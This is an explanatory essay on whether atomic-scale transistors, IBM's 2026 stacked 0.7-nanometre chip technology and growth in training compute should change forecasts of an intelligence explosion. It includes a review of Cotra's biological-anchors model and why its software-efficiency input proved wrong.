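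The transistor needs the cold because the silicon around the electrodes insulates them from each other only at very low temperatures. Heat also gives electrons energy, typically about 26 meV at room temperature, which is more than half the energy that is supposed to keep a second electron off the atom. Gerhard Klimeck, who led the simulations at Purdue, said a room-temperature computer would need some new way to keep the electrons in their channel.

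### Other atomic switches and memories

By 2012, physicists had been announcing single-atom transistors for ten years. In 2002, groups at Cornell and Harvard sent a current through molecules, one with a single cobalt atom at its centre and another with two vanadium atoms. Scientific American's *Scientists Fashion First Single-Molecule Transistors* reported that the groups could turn the current on and off but not amplify it, and that practical uses were a long way off.

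A group in Karlsruhe, Germany, built a switch in which an atom moves. Obermair, Xie and Schimmel (2010), in *The Single-Atom Transistor*, describe growing silver crystals on two gold electrodes about 50 nanometres apart until the crystals touched. They repeatedly dissolved and regrew the contact until it settled into two stable arrangements. A small change in the gate voltage then moved one silver atom into or out of the gap, closing or opening the circuit.

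Unlike the Sydney transistor, this switch works at room temperature. Its measured switching time was 3 to 5 microseconds, the limit of the measuring equipment. A 3-gigahertz processor completes 9,000 to 15,000 clock cycles in that time. The group predicted that the atom itself would need only picoseconds, or millionths of a microsecond, but could not measure this.

*How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics* (Brown, 2012) reports that in January 2012 IBM announced it had used the scanning tunnelling microscope to store one bit of data magnetically on 12 atoms. The best hard drives used about a million atoms per bit, roughly 80,000 times as many, but IBM's bit, like the Sydney transistor, needed very low temperatures.

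The Sydney device was one of a series that began in 2002, long before anyone could have called an intelligence explosion close. Someone who treated each announcement in the series as a sign of an intelligence explosion would have been warning of one since then.

### From one atom to the singularity

The Sydney team encouraged people to compare the device with the chip industry's schedule. In a video, they put it eight to ten years ahead of industry. The reasoning was that transistors would reach the size of an atom around 2020 if they kept shrinking at the usual rate. Readers discussed the claim in comments reproduced in RealClearMarkets' *The End Of Moore's Law Is In Sight* (2012), and one concluded that "the heir to silicon is closer than we think".

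On the day the result came out, the blog Enhancing Theology argued that if technology was ahead of schedule, Kurzweil's forecasts deserved more attention. The post said that smaller and more powerful processors would make more intelligent machines possible, and that Kurzweil expected machines with greater than human intelligence within a few decades. It ended by asking whether our inventions would then become the inventors, and whether they would still need us.

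Other devices prompted similar speculation. In 2013, Motherboard opened a half-joking article about an IBM patent on a graphene transistor with "Next stop, the singularity". The article called the device a "single atom" transistor, but graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which can contain any number of atoms.

LessWrong, a forum where people often debate the future of AI, had a more serious discussion in 2012. A user called keefe posted *How does remote Joule heating of carbon nanotubes advance singularity timelines?* about an experiment on carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of graphene. When the experimenters sent a current through a nanotube, at least 84% of the power heated the material underneath instead of the tube. Keefe thought this might help with overheating, which had stopped clock speeds from rising.

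One reply argued that nanotechnology is promising, but that news about it does little to show when a singularity will happen. A forecast of 2100, for example, already assumes many inventions between now and then. It does not depend on whether engineers solve the heating problem this year and some other problem in ten years, or the reverse. A commenter in the thread also found extrapolating the price of computing power equal to the brain's much more reliable than reacting to news that somebody has invented "subtechnology 734 out of ~5k necessary".

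Keefe objected that forecasting from past trends makes little sense for an event after which nobody can predict anything. Someone answered that people usually compare the event to the arrival of farming and of industry. Another commenter thought faster chips mattered little, because once somebody has a working AI program, speeding it up or raising money for more hardware is the easier part. Keefe replied that people underestimate how much computing even simple pattern recognition takes. Keefe had a point, since modern AI needed enormous computing power. But that power came from ordinary chips, so the nanotube experiment would still have been a poor guide to the date.

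Someone whose forecast assumes that hardware will keep improving has already counted ordinary inventions, and would count them twice by moving the date for each one. But an invention that puts hardware well ahead of the trend could justify an earlier date. The Sydney team said their transistor was eight to ten years ahead. Whether it was depends on how small the whole device is and how quickly anyone can make it.

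### The rest of the device

Only the part that switches is one atom wide. The two electrodes are about 20 nanometres apart and the two gates 108 nanometres apart, so the atom sits in a rectangle of about 2,200 square nanometres. A silicon surface of that size has room for about 15,000 atoms, not counting the space taken up by the electrodes and gates. Ducklin pointed out these distances within days of the announcement in *World abuzz over single-atom transistor* (2012), and added that a processor needs billions of densely packed transistors that work at room temperature.

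IBM's 0.7-nanometre technology of 2026 fits 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, according to Live Science. If a fingernail measures about one square centimetre, each transistor takes up an average of 1,000 square nanometres, including its share of the wiring. The single-atom transistor takes up more than twice that area without any wiring. A better design could be more compact, but Fuechsle and colleagues kept the gates that far from the electrodes to prevent current from leaking between them.

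The forecast that industry would catch up in eight to ten years has also expired, and mass-produced chips did not have single-atom transistors by 2022. In the 2025 roadmap, one group of contributors put the limit of conventional patterning at lines about 15 nanometres wide, or about 40 silicon atoms. Another group expected the best machines to reach 8 nanometres soon. Even at 8 nanometres, industry would still be far from the precision of the 2012 device.

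### Writing 100 billion transistors

The bigger obstacle is speed, because a scanning tunnelling microscope works on one spot at a time. If it could place one transistor per second, building a chip with 100 billion of them would take about 3,200 years.

Actual speeds can be higher. Schofield and colleagues give a rate of about 100 atoms per second at full precision, which would make about 17 transistors per second if each needed only the six-atom patch in the middle and no electrodes or gates. Simmons's company, Silicon Quantum Computing (2026), reports that in November 2025 it patterned 250,000 qubit registers in eight hours, or nearly nine per second. A register differs from a transistor, being a tiny group of phosphorus atoms that holds qubits, but the rate gives an idea of what the best equipment can do.

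| Rate | Time for 100 billion |
|---|---|
| One transistor per second | 3,200 years |
| 250,000 patterns in eight hours | 365 years |
| 100 atoms per second, six atoms per transistor | 190 years |

At the company's rate, making one chip per day would take about 133,000 machines. A faster mode of the microscope handles about 1,000 atoms per second, but it lacks the atomic precision that was the reason for using the microscope.

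Errors are another difficulty. The roadmap reports that arsenic, an alternative to phosphorus, goes into the crystal correctly about 97% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting 100 atoms right in a row is about 5%, and a chip with 100 billion transistors would have about 3 billion faulty ones.

Paul Weiss, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Brown in 2012 that "we're never going to make a billion transistors by manipulating individual atoms". Weiss hoped that researchers could instead learn from such devices and find chemical reactions that produce the same structures in bulk.

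Two other methods get around the speed limit, but both give up some precision. The first is to write a pattern once and stamp out copies. Zyvex Labs, a company in Texas, has used the microscope to help make stamps with lines as narrow as 6 nanometres, or about 16 silicon atoms. This could make the technique useful to ordinary chip makers, because the microscope's slowness matters less if it only has to make the master stamp.

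The second is to remove the hydrogen with extreme ultraviolet light, which chip factories already use to print their finest patterns. Light can treat a whole area at once, but this reaction needs up to 18,000 joules per square centimetre. Current machines deliver about 6 watts to the silicon, so that dose would take 50 minutes for each square centimetre. This may be acceptable for quantum computers, which need far fewer parts, but it is very slow for ordinary processors. By early 2025 nobody had made a working quantum device this way.

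### What became of the technique

Simmons and others founded Silicon Quantum Computing in 2017, and most of the progress since then has been towards quantum computers. Simmons's group made its first integrated circuit with atomic precision in 2022. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (Edlbauer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor made from two clusters of phosphorus atoms, one of four atoms and one of five, placed 13 nanometres apart. The atoms in each cluster share an electron, and the nine nuclei and two electrons make up the 11 qubits. Operations on them succeed between 99.5% and 99.99% of the time. Thirteen years after the single-atom transistor, the processor still needed refrigeration, and the experimenters kept it at 0.016 degrees above absolute zero.

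In February 2026 the company launched a simulator with 15,000 registers, which customers can have arranged to imitate a material they want to study, such as a magnet or a superconductor. The company can design, make and test a new chip in less than a week. This is a big advance on one hand-built transistor, but the simulator is for studying materials and is not a general-purpose computer. The company also sells a quantum machine-learning system, Watermelon, to customers in telecommunications and defence.

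Even quantum computing may not need hand-placed atoms. *Imec and Diraq Demonstrate First Coherent Operation* (Oliver, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Belgian research centre imec and the Australian company Diraq announced a row of eight working silicon qubits, which imec had made with a process compatible with standard chip manufacturing. Some contributors to the roadmap had already concluded that the scanning tunnelling microscope alone could not viably mass-produce quantum electronics. They wanted factories to do most of the fabrication and the microscope to add only the parts that need atomic precision.

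This outcome was foreseeable. Physics Today's *NY Times* (2012) quotes a *Nature Nanotechnology* commentary, published at the time of the 2012 result, that called the technique "not directly applicable on an industrial scale". Simmons said then that the work was meant more to build a future technology than to improve an existing one, and that it did not settle whether large quantum computers were possible.

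### How far to move a forecast

Stan Williams, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, gave the best argument for taking the device seriously as a sign of faster computers. He told Brown that nobody will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new factory without some confidence that the technology will work. Other groups had found that silicon wires thinner than 10 nanometres tended to stop conducting well. Simmons's group had just made a conducting wire four atoms wide, and then a transistor with one atom in the middle. These results removed a reason to fear that silicon electronics would fail long before reaching the size of an atom.

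Klimeck called the single-atom transistor "the physical limit of Moore's Law", since nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom. People read the device both as a sign that Moore's law was ahead of schedule and as a sign that it was nearly over, but neither reading gives a date for AI.

Williams also said that making transistors a thousand times better would have no effect on a modern computer, because the limits lay in storing and moving data. That is an exaggeration, though moving data often limits today's AI models too. Williams estimated that development costs at least ten times as much as research, and that bringing a product to market costs ten times as much again. Research is then only about 1% of the total cost, and the single-atom transistor was still at the research stage in 2012.

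The single-atom transistor should have moved forecasts of an intelligence explosion very little, even on generous assumptions. Suppose that someone in 2012 thought the date depended entirely on transistors, and that atom-by-atom manufacturing would bring it forward by eight to ten years if it worked. If they gave it a 1% chance of working in time, the expected date would move forward by 1% of that, or about a month. A more realistic forecaster would have moved it less, because software matters too.

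A device can be a sign of an approaching explosion without helping to cause one, but this one was a weak sign, because hardly any of the work behind it depended on how close AI was to improving itself. Simmons's group had been working towards it since about 2000, because of Kane's proposal and because silicon parts were bound to reach the atomic scale eventually. The Australian government gave the group long-term funding, and the US Army added money that depended on yearly milestones. To use invented figures, if the chance of success by 2012 was 51% with an explosion on the way and 50% without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, and a 10% probability of an approaching explosion would rise to 10.2%.

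AI has since advanced enormously without using single-atom transistors, so a forecaster in 2026 has no reason to keep even that small adjustment.

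## IBM's 0.7-nanometre chip technology of 2026

The AI systems of 2026 run on ordinary silicon chips, so news about those chips is more relevant to AI than a single-atom transistor is. On 25 June 2026, IBM (2026) announced what it called the world's first chip technology below 1 nanometre, which fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. The actual dimensions of the transistors have changed much less since IBM announced its "2-nanometre" technology in 2021 than the number in the name, which fell by almost two thirds to 0.7.

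### Stacking instead of shrinking

Logic chips pair two types of transistor. Electrons carry the current in n-type transistors, while "holes" (places where an electron is missing) carry it in p-type transistors. The same input voltage switches one type on and the other off. One transistor of each type makes an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.

In both types, the gate controls the current flowing through a piece of silicon called the channel. As channels got shorter, flat ones began to leak. Chip makers therefore turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, and then into thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets, with the gate all the way round, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). Mainstream processors with nanosheets went on sale in late 2025.

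Nanosheet chips still have their n-type and p-type transistors side by side. IBM's new design, the nanostack, puts one type above the other:

1. Engineers build the p-type transistors on a silicon wafer.
2. They bond a thin layer of fresh silicon on top. Its crystal has a different orientation, because electrons and holes move most easily in differently oriented silicon.
3. They build the n-type transistors in the new layer and wire them up.
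4. They attach another wafer on top for support, turn everything over and remove the original wafer.
5. They wire up the p-type transistors from the side they have just exposed.

The third step needs heat, which can damage the transistors underneath. With the usual kind of gate, the heat raised the voltage at which a transistor switches on from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased leakage through the gate a hundredfold. IBM developed gates that hardly change when heated.

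IBM also shifted the upper transistors sideways, like bricks in a wall, so that wires can reach both layers directly. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors. More Than Moore calculated that a cell takes up about 6,045 square nanometres in IBM's 2-nanometre technology. Stacking the transistors directly on top of each other reduces this to 3,953, and shifting them reduces it to 2,958, which is 51% less than in the 2-nanometre technology.

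Other companies are also working on stacked transistors. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) lists a Samsung paper on them from the same month.

### What "0.7 nanometre" means

The name "0.7-nanometre" refers to a process node, a generation of chip manufacturing. Node names such as "90 nanometre" used to match the size of features on the chip. Cutress (2021), in *IBM Creates First 2nm Chip*, explained that node names now refer to an imaginary flat transistor that would give an equivalent result.

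IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* can confuse readers about what the 0.7-nanometre figure means. It describes the new nodes as 0.7 nanometres wide and says a red blood cell is 10,000 times wider, but later explains that the figure refers to a generation of chips and does not match the width of the wires.

| | "2 nanometre" (2021) | "0.7 nanometre" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of each sheet | 5 nm | about 5 nm |
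| Gap between sheets | 5 nm | about 9 nm |
| Distance from one gate to the next | 44–48 nm | 42–45 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 120–140 nm | 64–72 nm |

The channel in each transistor consists of three sheets, each about 15 silicon atoms thick, according to Engadget's *IBM says it has created the world's first sub-1 nanometer chip*. The sheets are no thinner than in 2021 and the gates are hardly any closer together. Only the height of the cell fell substantially, mainly because the two types of transistor no longer sit side by side. The density nearly doubled, whereas it would have risen by a factor of (2/0.7)², or about eight, if the names were real lengths.

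### What IBM built and what it projected

IBM made nanostack transistors on test wafers and showed that an inverter built from them works. It bonded the layers with an insulator less than 30 nanometres thick, which varied by no more than 1.5 nanometres across a 300-millimetre wafer.

The headline gains are projections. In the abstract of its technical paper, IBM (2025) used "we project" for three figures: cells half the size of those at the 2-nanometre node, about 50% more performance at the same power, and about 70% less power at the same performance. It used "demonstrate" only for the method of building the stack. The figure of 100 billion transistors is therefore the number the design would allow on a full chip, whereas an inverter needs two.

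A chip maker also cannot get the full speed gain and the full power saving together, as ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology* points out. Large projections are normal at this stage. IBM (2021) projected 45% more performance or 75% less energy use for its 2-nanometre technology, compared with 7-nanometre chips.

IBM's researchers expect an AI chip made with the new technology to perform 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times the 1,500 trillion of popular chips today, which could cut the training of a large model from about three months to a couple of weeks. Twice the density and 50% more speed would give only a threefold gain. The remaining factor of two likely comes at least partly from the fact that most of today's AI chips use processes older than the 2-nanometre node.

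The estimate also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which IBM did not specify. NVIDIA's Rubin chip already reaches more than five times IBM's figure on 4-bit numbers. Training would become six times faster only if memory and the connections between chips kept up. IBM has made some progress on memory, reporting on-chip memory cells 40% smaller than those in its 2-nanometre technology.

IBM sees a path to production in "as early as the next 5 years", which means 2031 at the earliest. The timeline for its previous technology, the 2-nanometre design announced in 2021, suggests that this is optimistic. The Japanese company Rapidus licensed that design and aims to produce it at scale in the second half of 2027, six years after the announcement. IBM expects wide adoption of 2-nanometre chips only towards the end of the decade, followed by 1.4-nanometre and 1-nanometre generations.

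The technology still needs considerable work. IBM's *What is a nanostack?* lists what is still needed, including bonding materials that conduct heat better, ways to inspect three-dimensional structures, and design software that can handle them. Tom's Hardware's *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* adds that any defect where the wafers meet can ruin the stack, and that using two wafers raises costs.

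Nanostack chips may also never reach the market. In *IBM Debuts Nanostack Technology For Sub-1nm Chips*, LaPedus argues that the industry cannot afford to develop both IBM's design and the rival stacked transistors of Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The rival design has more support and could appear around 2031. Transistors will become denser even if the industry chooses the rival design, so a forecast of AI hardware does not depend much on which one succeeds.

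### Measuring the curve

IBM told Cutress in 2021 that a fingernail means 150 square millimetres. The 50 billion transistors it announced that year therefore work out at 333 million per square millimetre, and the new technology's 100 billion at 667 million. Each transistor in the new technology takes up 1,500 square nanometres on average on this definition, compared with 1,000 if a fingernail were one square centimetre.

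Doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.149). Moore's law, a doubling every two years, requires about 41% a year (2^(1/2) ≈ 1.414). At that rate, the 50 billion transistors of 2021 would have become about 283 billion by 2026.

Two older announcements extend the series. IBM (2015) claimed more than 20 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, and IBM (2017) claimed 30 billion.

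| Year | Node name | Transistors per "fingernail" | Growth per year since the previous announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 nm | 20 billion | |
| 2017 | 5 nm | 30 billion | 22% |
| 2021 | 2 nm | 50 billion | 14% |
| 2026 | 0.7 nm | nearly 100 billion | 15% |

The first two growth rates are less certain than the last, because IBM may have had a different fingernail in mind before 2021.

Announcements from one laboratory are easier to compare because they all come from the same stage of development, but IBM chooses when to announce and quotes its best figures. More Than Moore recalculated the densities from the cell dimensions, using an Intel formula, and got 219 to 273 million transistors per square millimetre for the 2021 technology and about 382 to 548 million for the new one. Growth is 7% a year from the highest 2021 density to the lowest new one, and 20% a year from the lowest to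 the highest, which is still only half the rate that Moore's law requires.

A laboratory record also doesn't show what anyone can buy. By More Than Moore's figures, the density of TSMC's densest process rose from 108 million transistors per square millimetre for the one introduced in 2018 to 236 million for the one introduced in late 2025, or about 12% a year. Measured from the previous process, introduced in 2017, the rise was about 20% a year. The transistor count of the best consumer graphics card rose faster, by about 29% a year between 2018 and 2025, partly because the 2018 card used an older process than the best one then available.

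So the slowdown does not result just from comparing two press releases, though its size depends on the measure. Cost also matters, because a stacked chip with twice the transistors at twice the price would not continue Moore's original curve. IBM has published no costs for the nanostack.

### More researchers for each doubling

Density kept doubling for decades partly because companies put more and more people to work on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the total research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while chip density grew at a roughly constant rate of about 35% a year.

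Each researcher's contribution to that growth therefore fell by almost 7% a year, or by half about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade to keep density growing at the same rate. This is the evidence behind Thorstad's point that each doubling of density takes more design work than the last.

The figure of 18 is approximate, because companies also spend research money on things other than density, such as saving power or designing new products. But even if half the increase went to other things, density research would still have needed nine times as many people.

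This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI systems could supply some of the extra researchers. They would have to make up for the yearly decline before they could speed up progress. Chip research also requires building and testing wafers. IBM took a year to model and develop its thin bonding layer, and a thousand extra designers would still have to wait for the factory equipment.

### The remaining physical limits

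Transistors are still well above the size of an atom, but several effects get in the way before they can shrink that far.

One of them is tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier that it does not have enough energy to climb over. When a transistor is off, the gate holds up such a barrier in the channel. In a simple model, the chance that an electron gets through is about

e^(−2κd), where κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

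Here d is the length of the barrier, φ its height, m the effective mass of the electron in silicon and ħ the reduced Planck constant. With a barrier of 0.35 electronvolts, to match the switching voltage of IBM's transistors, and an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron, each nanometre removed from the barrier makes tunnelling about 14 times more likely. At 12 nanometres, the gate length of IBM's 2021 transistors, the chance is about one in 60 trillion. It rises to about one in half a million at 5 nanometres and one in 2,800 at 3.

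Heat also lets a few electrons over the barrier. At room temperature the chance of that is roughly one in 760,000, so in this model tunnelling becomes the bigger leak below a length of about 5 nanometres. A silicon transistor with a gate 0.7 nanometres long would hardly switch off.

Electrons going over the barrier also limit how far engineers can lower the voltage. At room temperature, reducing the current through an ordinary transistor by a factor of ten requires changing the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts, however well the transistor is made. IBM's new transistors are already close to that limit, at 68 to 70 millivolts. At 70 millivolts per factor of ten, a transistor that switches on at 0.35 volts still leaks, when off, about a hundred-thousandth of the current it carries at that voltage. Lowering the switching voltage by 70 millivolts would increase the leak tenfold in each of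 100 billion transistors. This is a large part of why voltages stopped falling and clock speeds levelled off around 2004.

Stacking makes heat harder to remove. If a circuit takes up half the area and its maker uses IBM's projected gain for speed, the circuit consumes the same power as before, so each square millimetre of chip gives off twice as much heat. If the maker uses the gain to save power instead, the circuit consumes 0.3 times as much power, and heat per square millimetre falls to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of its former level. Many makers will probably have to give up some of the speed. The layer further from the cooling system will be harder to keep cool.

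Chips are much further from the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The RTX 5090 graphics card draws up to 575 watts and performs about 10^14 operations per second, so it uses about 5.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation, nearly two billion times the minimum for one bit.

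An operation on 32-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases 10,000 (an invented figure), the card still uses about 190,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for more than 17 halvings. IBM's projected saving of 70% would account for less than two of them. Real circuits will have to stop well short of the minimum, because heat would randomly flip bits stored with so little energy. But leakage and cooling will cause problems long before this limit does.

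### Channels one molecule thick

A gate can control a short channel better if the channel is thin, but silicon conducts poorly in sheets much thinner than today's 5 nanometres. Two-dimensional semiconductors, which are crystals that form complete layers only a few atoms thick, avoid this problem. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide, for example, measures about 0.65 nanometres, so a transistor made from it would have a channel that really is about 0.7 nanometres thick.

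In April 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported a working processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. The RTX 5090 has about 16 million times as many transistors. *Enabling static random-access memory cell scaling with monolithic 3D integration* describes how stacking molybdenum disulphide transistors reduced the area of memory cells by about 40%.

By June 2026 the work had moved closer to industry. The research centre imec presented n-type and p-type transistors with two-dimensional channels, made on a production line for standard 300-millimetre wafers. They were spaced 50 nanometres apart, close to the 42 to 45 nanometres of IBM's silicon design. But these were still test transistors, and the industry plans to use several generations of stacked silicon before adopting the material. The first of those generations is due around 2031, so factories are unlikely to use two-dimensional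 channels for ordinary processors before the late 2030s.

### Slower growth until 2040

*CMOS 2.0* (2025) calls further shrinking "extremely challenging", and IBM's move to stacking is consistent with that. Stacking can still add transistors, and IBM expects it to keep chips improving until 2040. If density grows at the recent rate of 15% a year from 2026 until then, it will rise about sevenfold, compared with 128-fold under Moore's law. Anyone who dates an intelligence explosion by extending Moore's law to 2040 is therefore assuming about 18 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the recent rate would provide.

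Factories might instead reach IBM's best recalculated density of 548 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, the earliest year IBM thinks possible. That would again be growth of about 15% a year from TSMC's process of late 2025. The announcement is therefore good evidence that hardware will keep improving, but it gives no reason to expect a return to the old pace.

IBM's announcement is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. IBM told More Than Moore that it began working on stacked transistors in 2014, and in 2023 industry plans already showed them as the successor to nanosheets. Someone who knew those plans should have expected an announcement like this one whether or not AI was close to improving itself.

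The AI boom may have helped a little. The conference where IBM presented its memory results had the theme "Advancing the AI Frontier through VLSI Innovation" (VLSI Symposium, *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits*, 2026). Demand for AI chips also gives manufacturers more money for research. But that demand comes from people using today's AI, and it could stay high for decades without an intelligence explosion. The likelihood ratio is therefore only slightly above 1.

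A sharp rise in the growth rate would be more informative, because it could mean that AI systems had begun to speed up chip research. The rate in IBM's series barely changed, from 14% a year before 2021 to 15% since. This is weak evidence about whether an explosion is near, because engineers did much of the work behind the 2026 announcement before AI systems could have helped them much. An explosion driven by better software also would not affect transistor density at first, and companies can increase their computing power much faster than 15% a year by buying more chips.

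## The growth of computing power used for AI

IBM's announcements show transistor density growing by about 15% a year. But the compute that companies use to train their best language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because they buy more chips and run them for longer. Forecasts of AI based on hardware therefore have to account for how much companies will spend, as well as how small transistors will get.

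### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how many operations per second a brain performs. Cotra instead asked how many operations it would take to train an AI system. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes this change in a short history of such forecasts.

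Cotra's forecast was about a "transformative model", meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. The research organisation Epoch AI divides the forecast into two questions in its guide: how much compute would it take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when could someone afford that much?

To answer the first question, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some finite amount of compute is enough. She drew six estimates, or anchors, from biology:

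- The lifetime anchor counts everything a brain computes from birth to the age of 32. Cotra raised the result about tenfold, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.
- The evolution anchor counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.
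- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that does as much computing as the brain for the same amount of experience. They differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. If that takes seconds, each lesson is cheap, and if it takes months, each lesson is expensive.
- The genome anchor makes the same assumption about computing, but gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

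| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | | 10% |

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Even the lifetime anchor was 100,000 times higher, and the most heavily weighted anchor was 300 billion times higher.

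The second question depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years as software improved. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, but never exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

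Combining the two halves gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040 and the date with a 10% chance from 2031 to 2026, according to Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts. Her main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for a transformative model. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because progress would then speed up and the other abilities would soon follow, which in effect made hers a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

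### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can work out how much compute AI needs from estimates of the compute used by the brain or by evolution. Those estimates apply only to the brain's algorithm and to evolution's blind search. An AI system would use a different algorithm, which might need far more compute or far less, and nobody will know which until somebody finds it. Similarly, nobody in 1850 could have predicted when people would fly from the amount of energy a bird uses.

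If this is right, a weighted average of the anchors does not help. Averaging reduces error when several methods measure the same thing imperfectly, but not when none of them measures it.

Yudkowsky also cited Charles Platt, the critic whom Vinge had tried to answer in 1993. Platt had noticed that human-level AI always seems to be about thirty years away, and Cotra's date of 2050 was exactly thirty years from 2020. Alexander's paraphrase of the dispute, on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, includes the defence that Cotra had applied the same method to earlier years and got about 2050 each time. That is a fair answer to Platt, because a fixed date gets closer every year, but the method could still be wrong.

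Karnofsky, who defended Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so an organised search with as much compute as evolution used should be more than enough. That amount is therefore an upper limit, though a very high one.

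Carl Shulman, who had worried about software in his 2010 work with Sandberg, now defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that over the history of AI, compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Extra compute had also improved the software, because researchers could run more experiments and try methods that were useless on small machines. Shulman also thought Moravec's approach had held up fairly well, although Moravec had not foreseen that the price of computing would fall more slowly.

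Shulman's argument also makes compute useful for forecasting even if nobody knows how much of it human-level AI requires. Suppose someone thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next ten orders of magnitude. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers 0.7 of an order of magnitude each year, so each year accounts for 7% of the probability. If growth slows to the pace of Moore's law, 41% a year, each year accounts for only 1.5%. Human-level AI is therefore more likely to arrive in a year when compute grows quickly than in a year when it grows slowly.

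The main point in dispute is whether algorithms improve in step with hardware. Paul Christiano used the example of Fritz, the chess program that won the computer world championship in 1995. A modern program could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold, which makes hardware look more important than algorithms. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the old program up to the standard of 2015. Although better hardware can make an old achievement cheap, a new one, such as human-level AI, may be impossible without a new algorithm. Yudkowsky was therefore right that compute alone could not determine when human-level AI would arrive.

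### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 there was enough evidence to check the forecast's inputs, and in February Alexander did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research.

Both forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but neither accounted for training runs getting longer. Their main error was about software efficiency, which tripled each year instead of growing by about 30% as they predicted.

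Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic efficiency was the input she had studied least. Her main source, a study of image-recognition programs, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months until 2019. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers would not be able to practise on one directly. Later work suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, where plenty of room for improvement remains, than on easy ones like the 2012 benchmark.

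Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, about three times the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. Software accounts for a factor of 2.3 of that difference (3.0 divided by 1.3), and hardware and longer runs account for the remaining factor of 1.3.

Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute reaches the most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10^34 operations, in 2041 at 3.6-fold annual growth and in 2031 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected the trends to slow and gave weight to higher requirements. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's forecast date moved from the early 2040s to 2030.

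One hardware input was also wrong by a factor of nearly ten. Cotra found in 2022 that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. At her rate of price decline, hardware alone would take eight years to make up the difference, but effective compute makes it up in less than two because spending and software are growing as well. An error in the starting point shifts the forecast by the same amount of time however far ahead the target is, unlike an error in the growth rate, which compounds every year.

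Cotra had also tried more cautious and more aggressive settings, which gave medians of 2090 and 2040 respectively. Even 2040 is later than many forecasts today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised the model for using single values for such uncertain trends, which made its range of dates too narrow. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. Nostalgebraist had also briefly mentioned that the software forecast rested on a single paper, which turned out to be a much more important problem.

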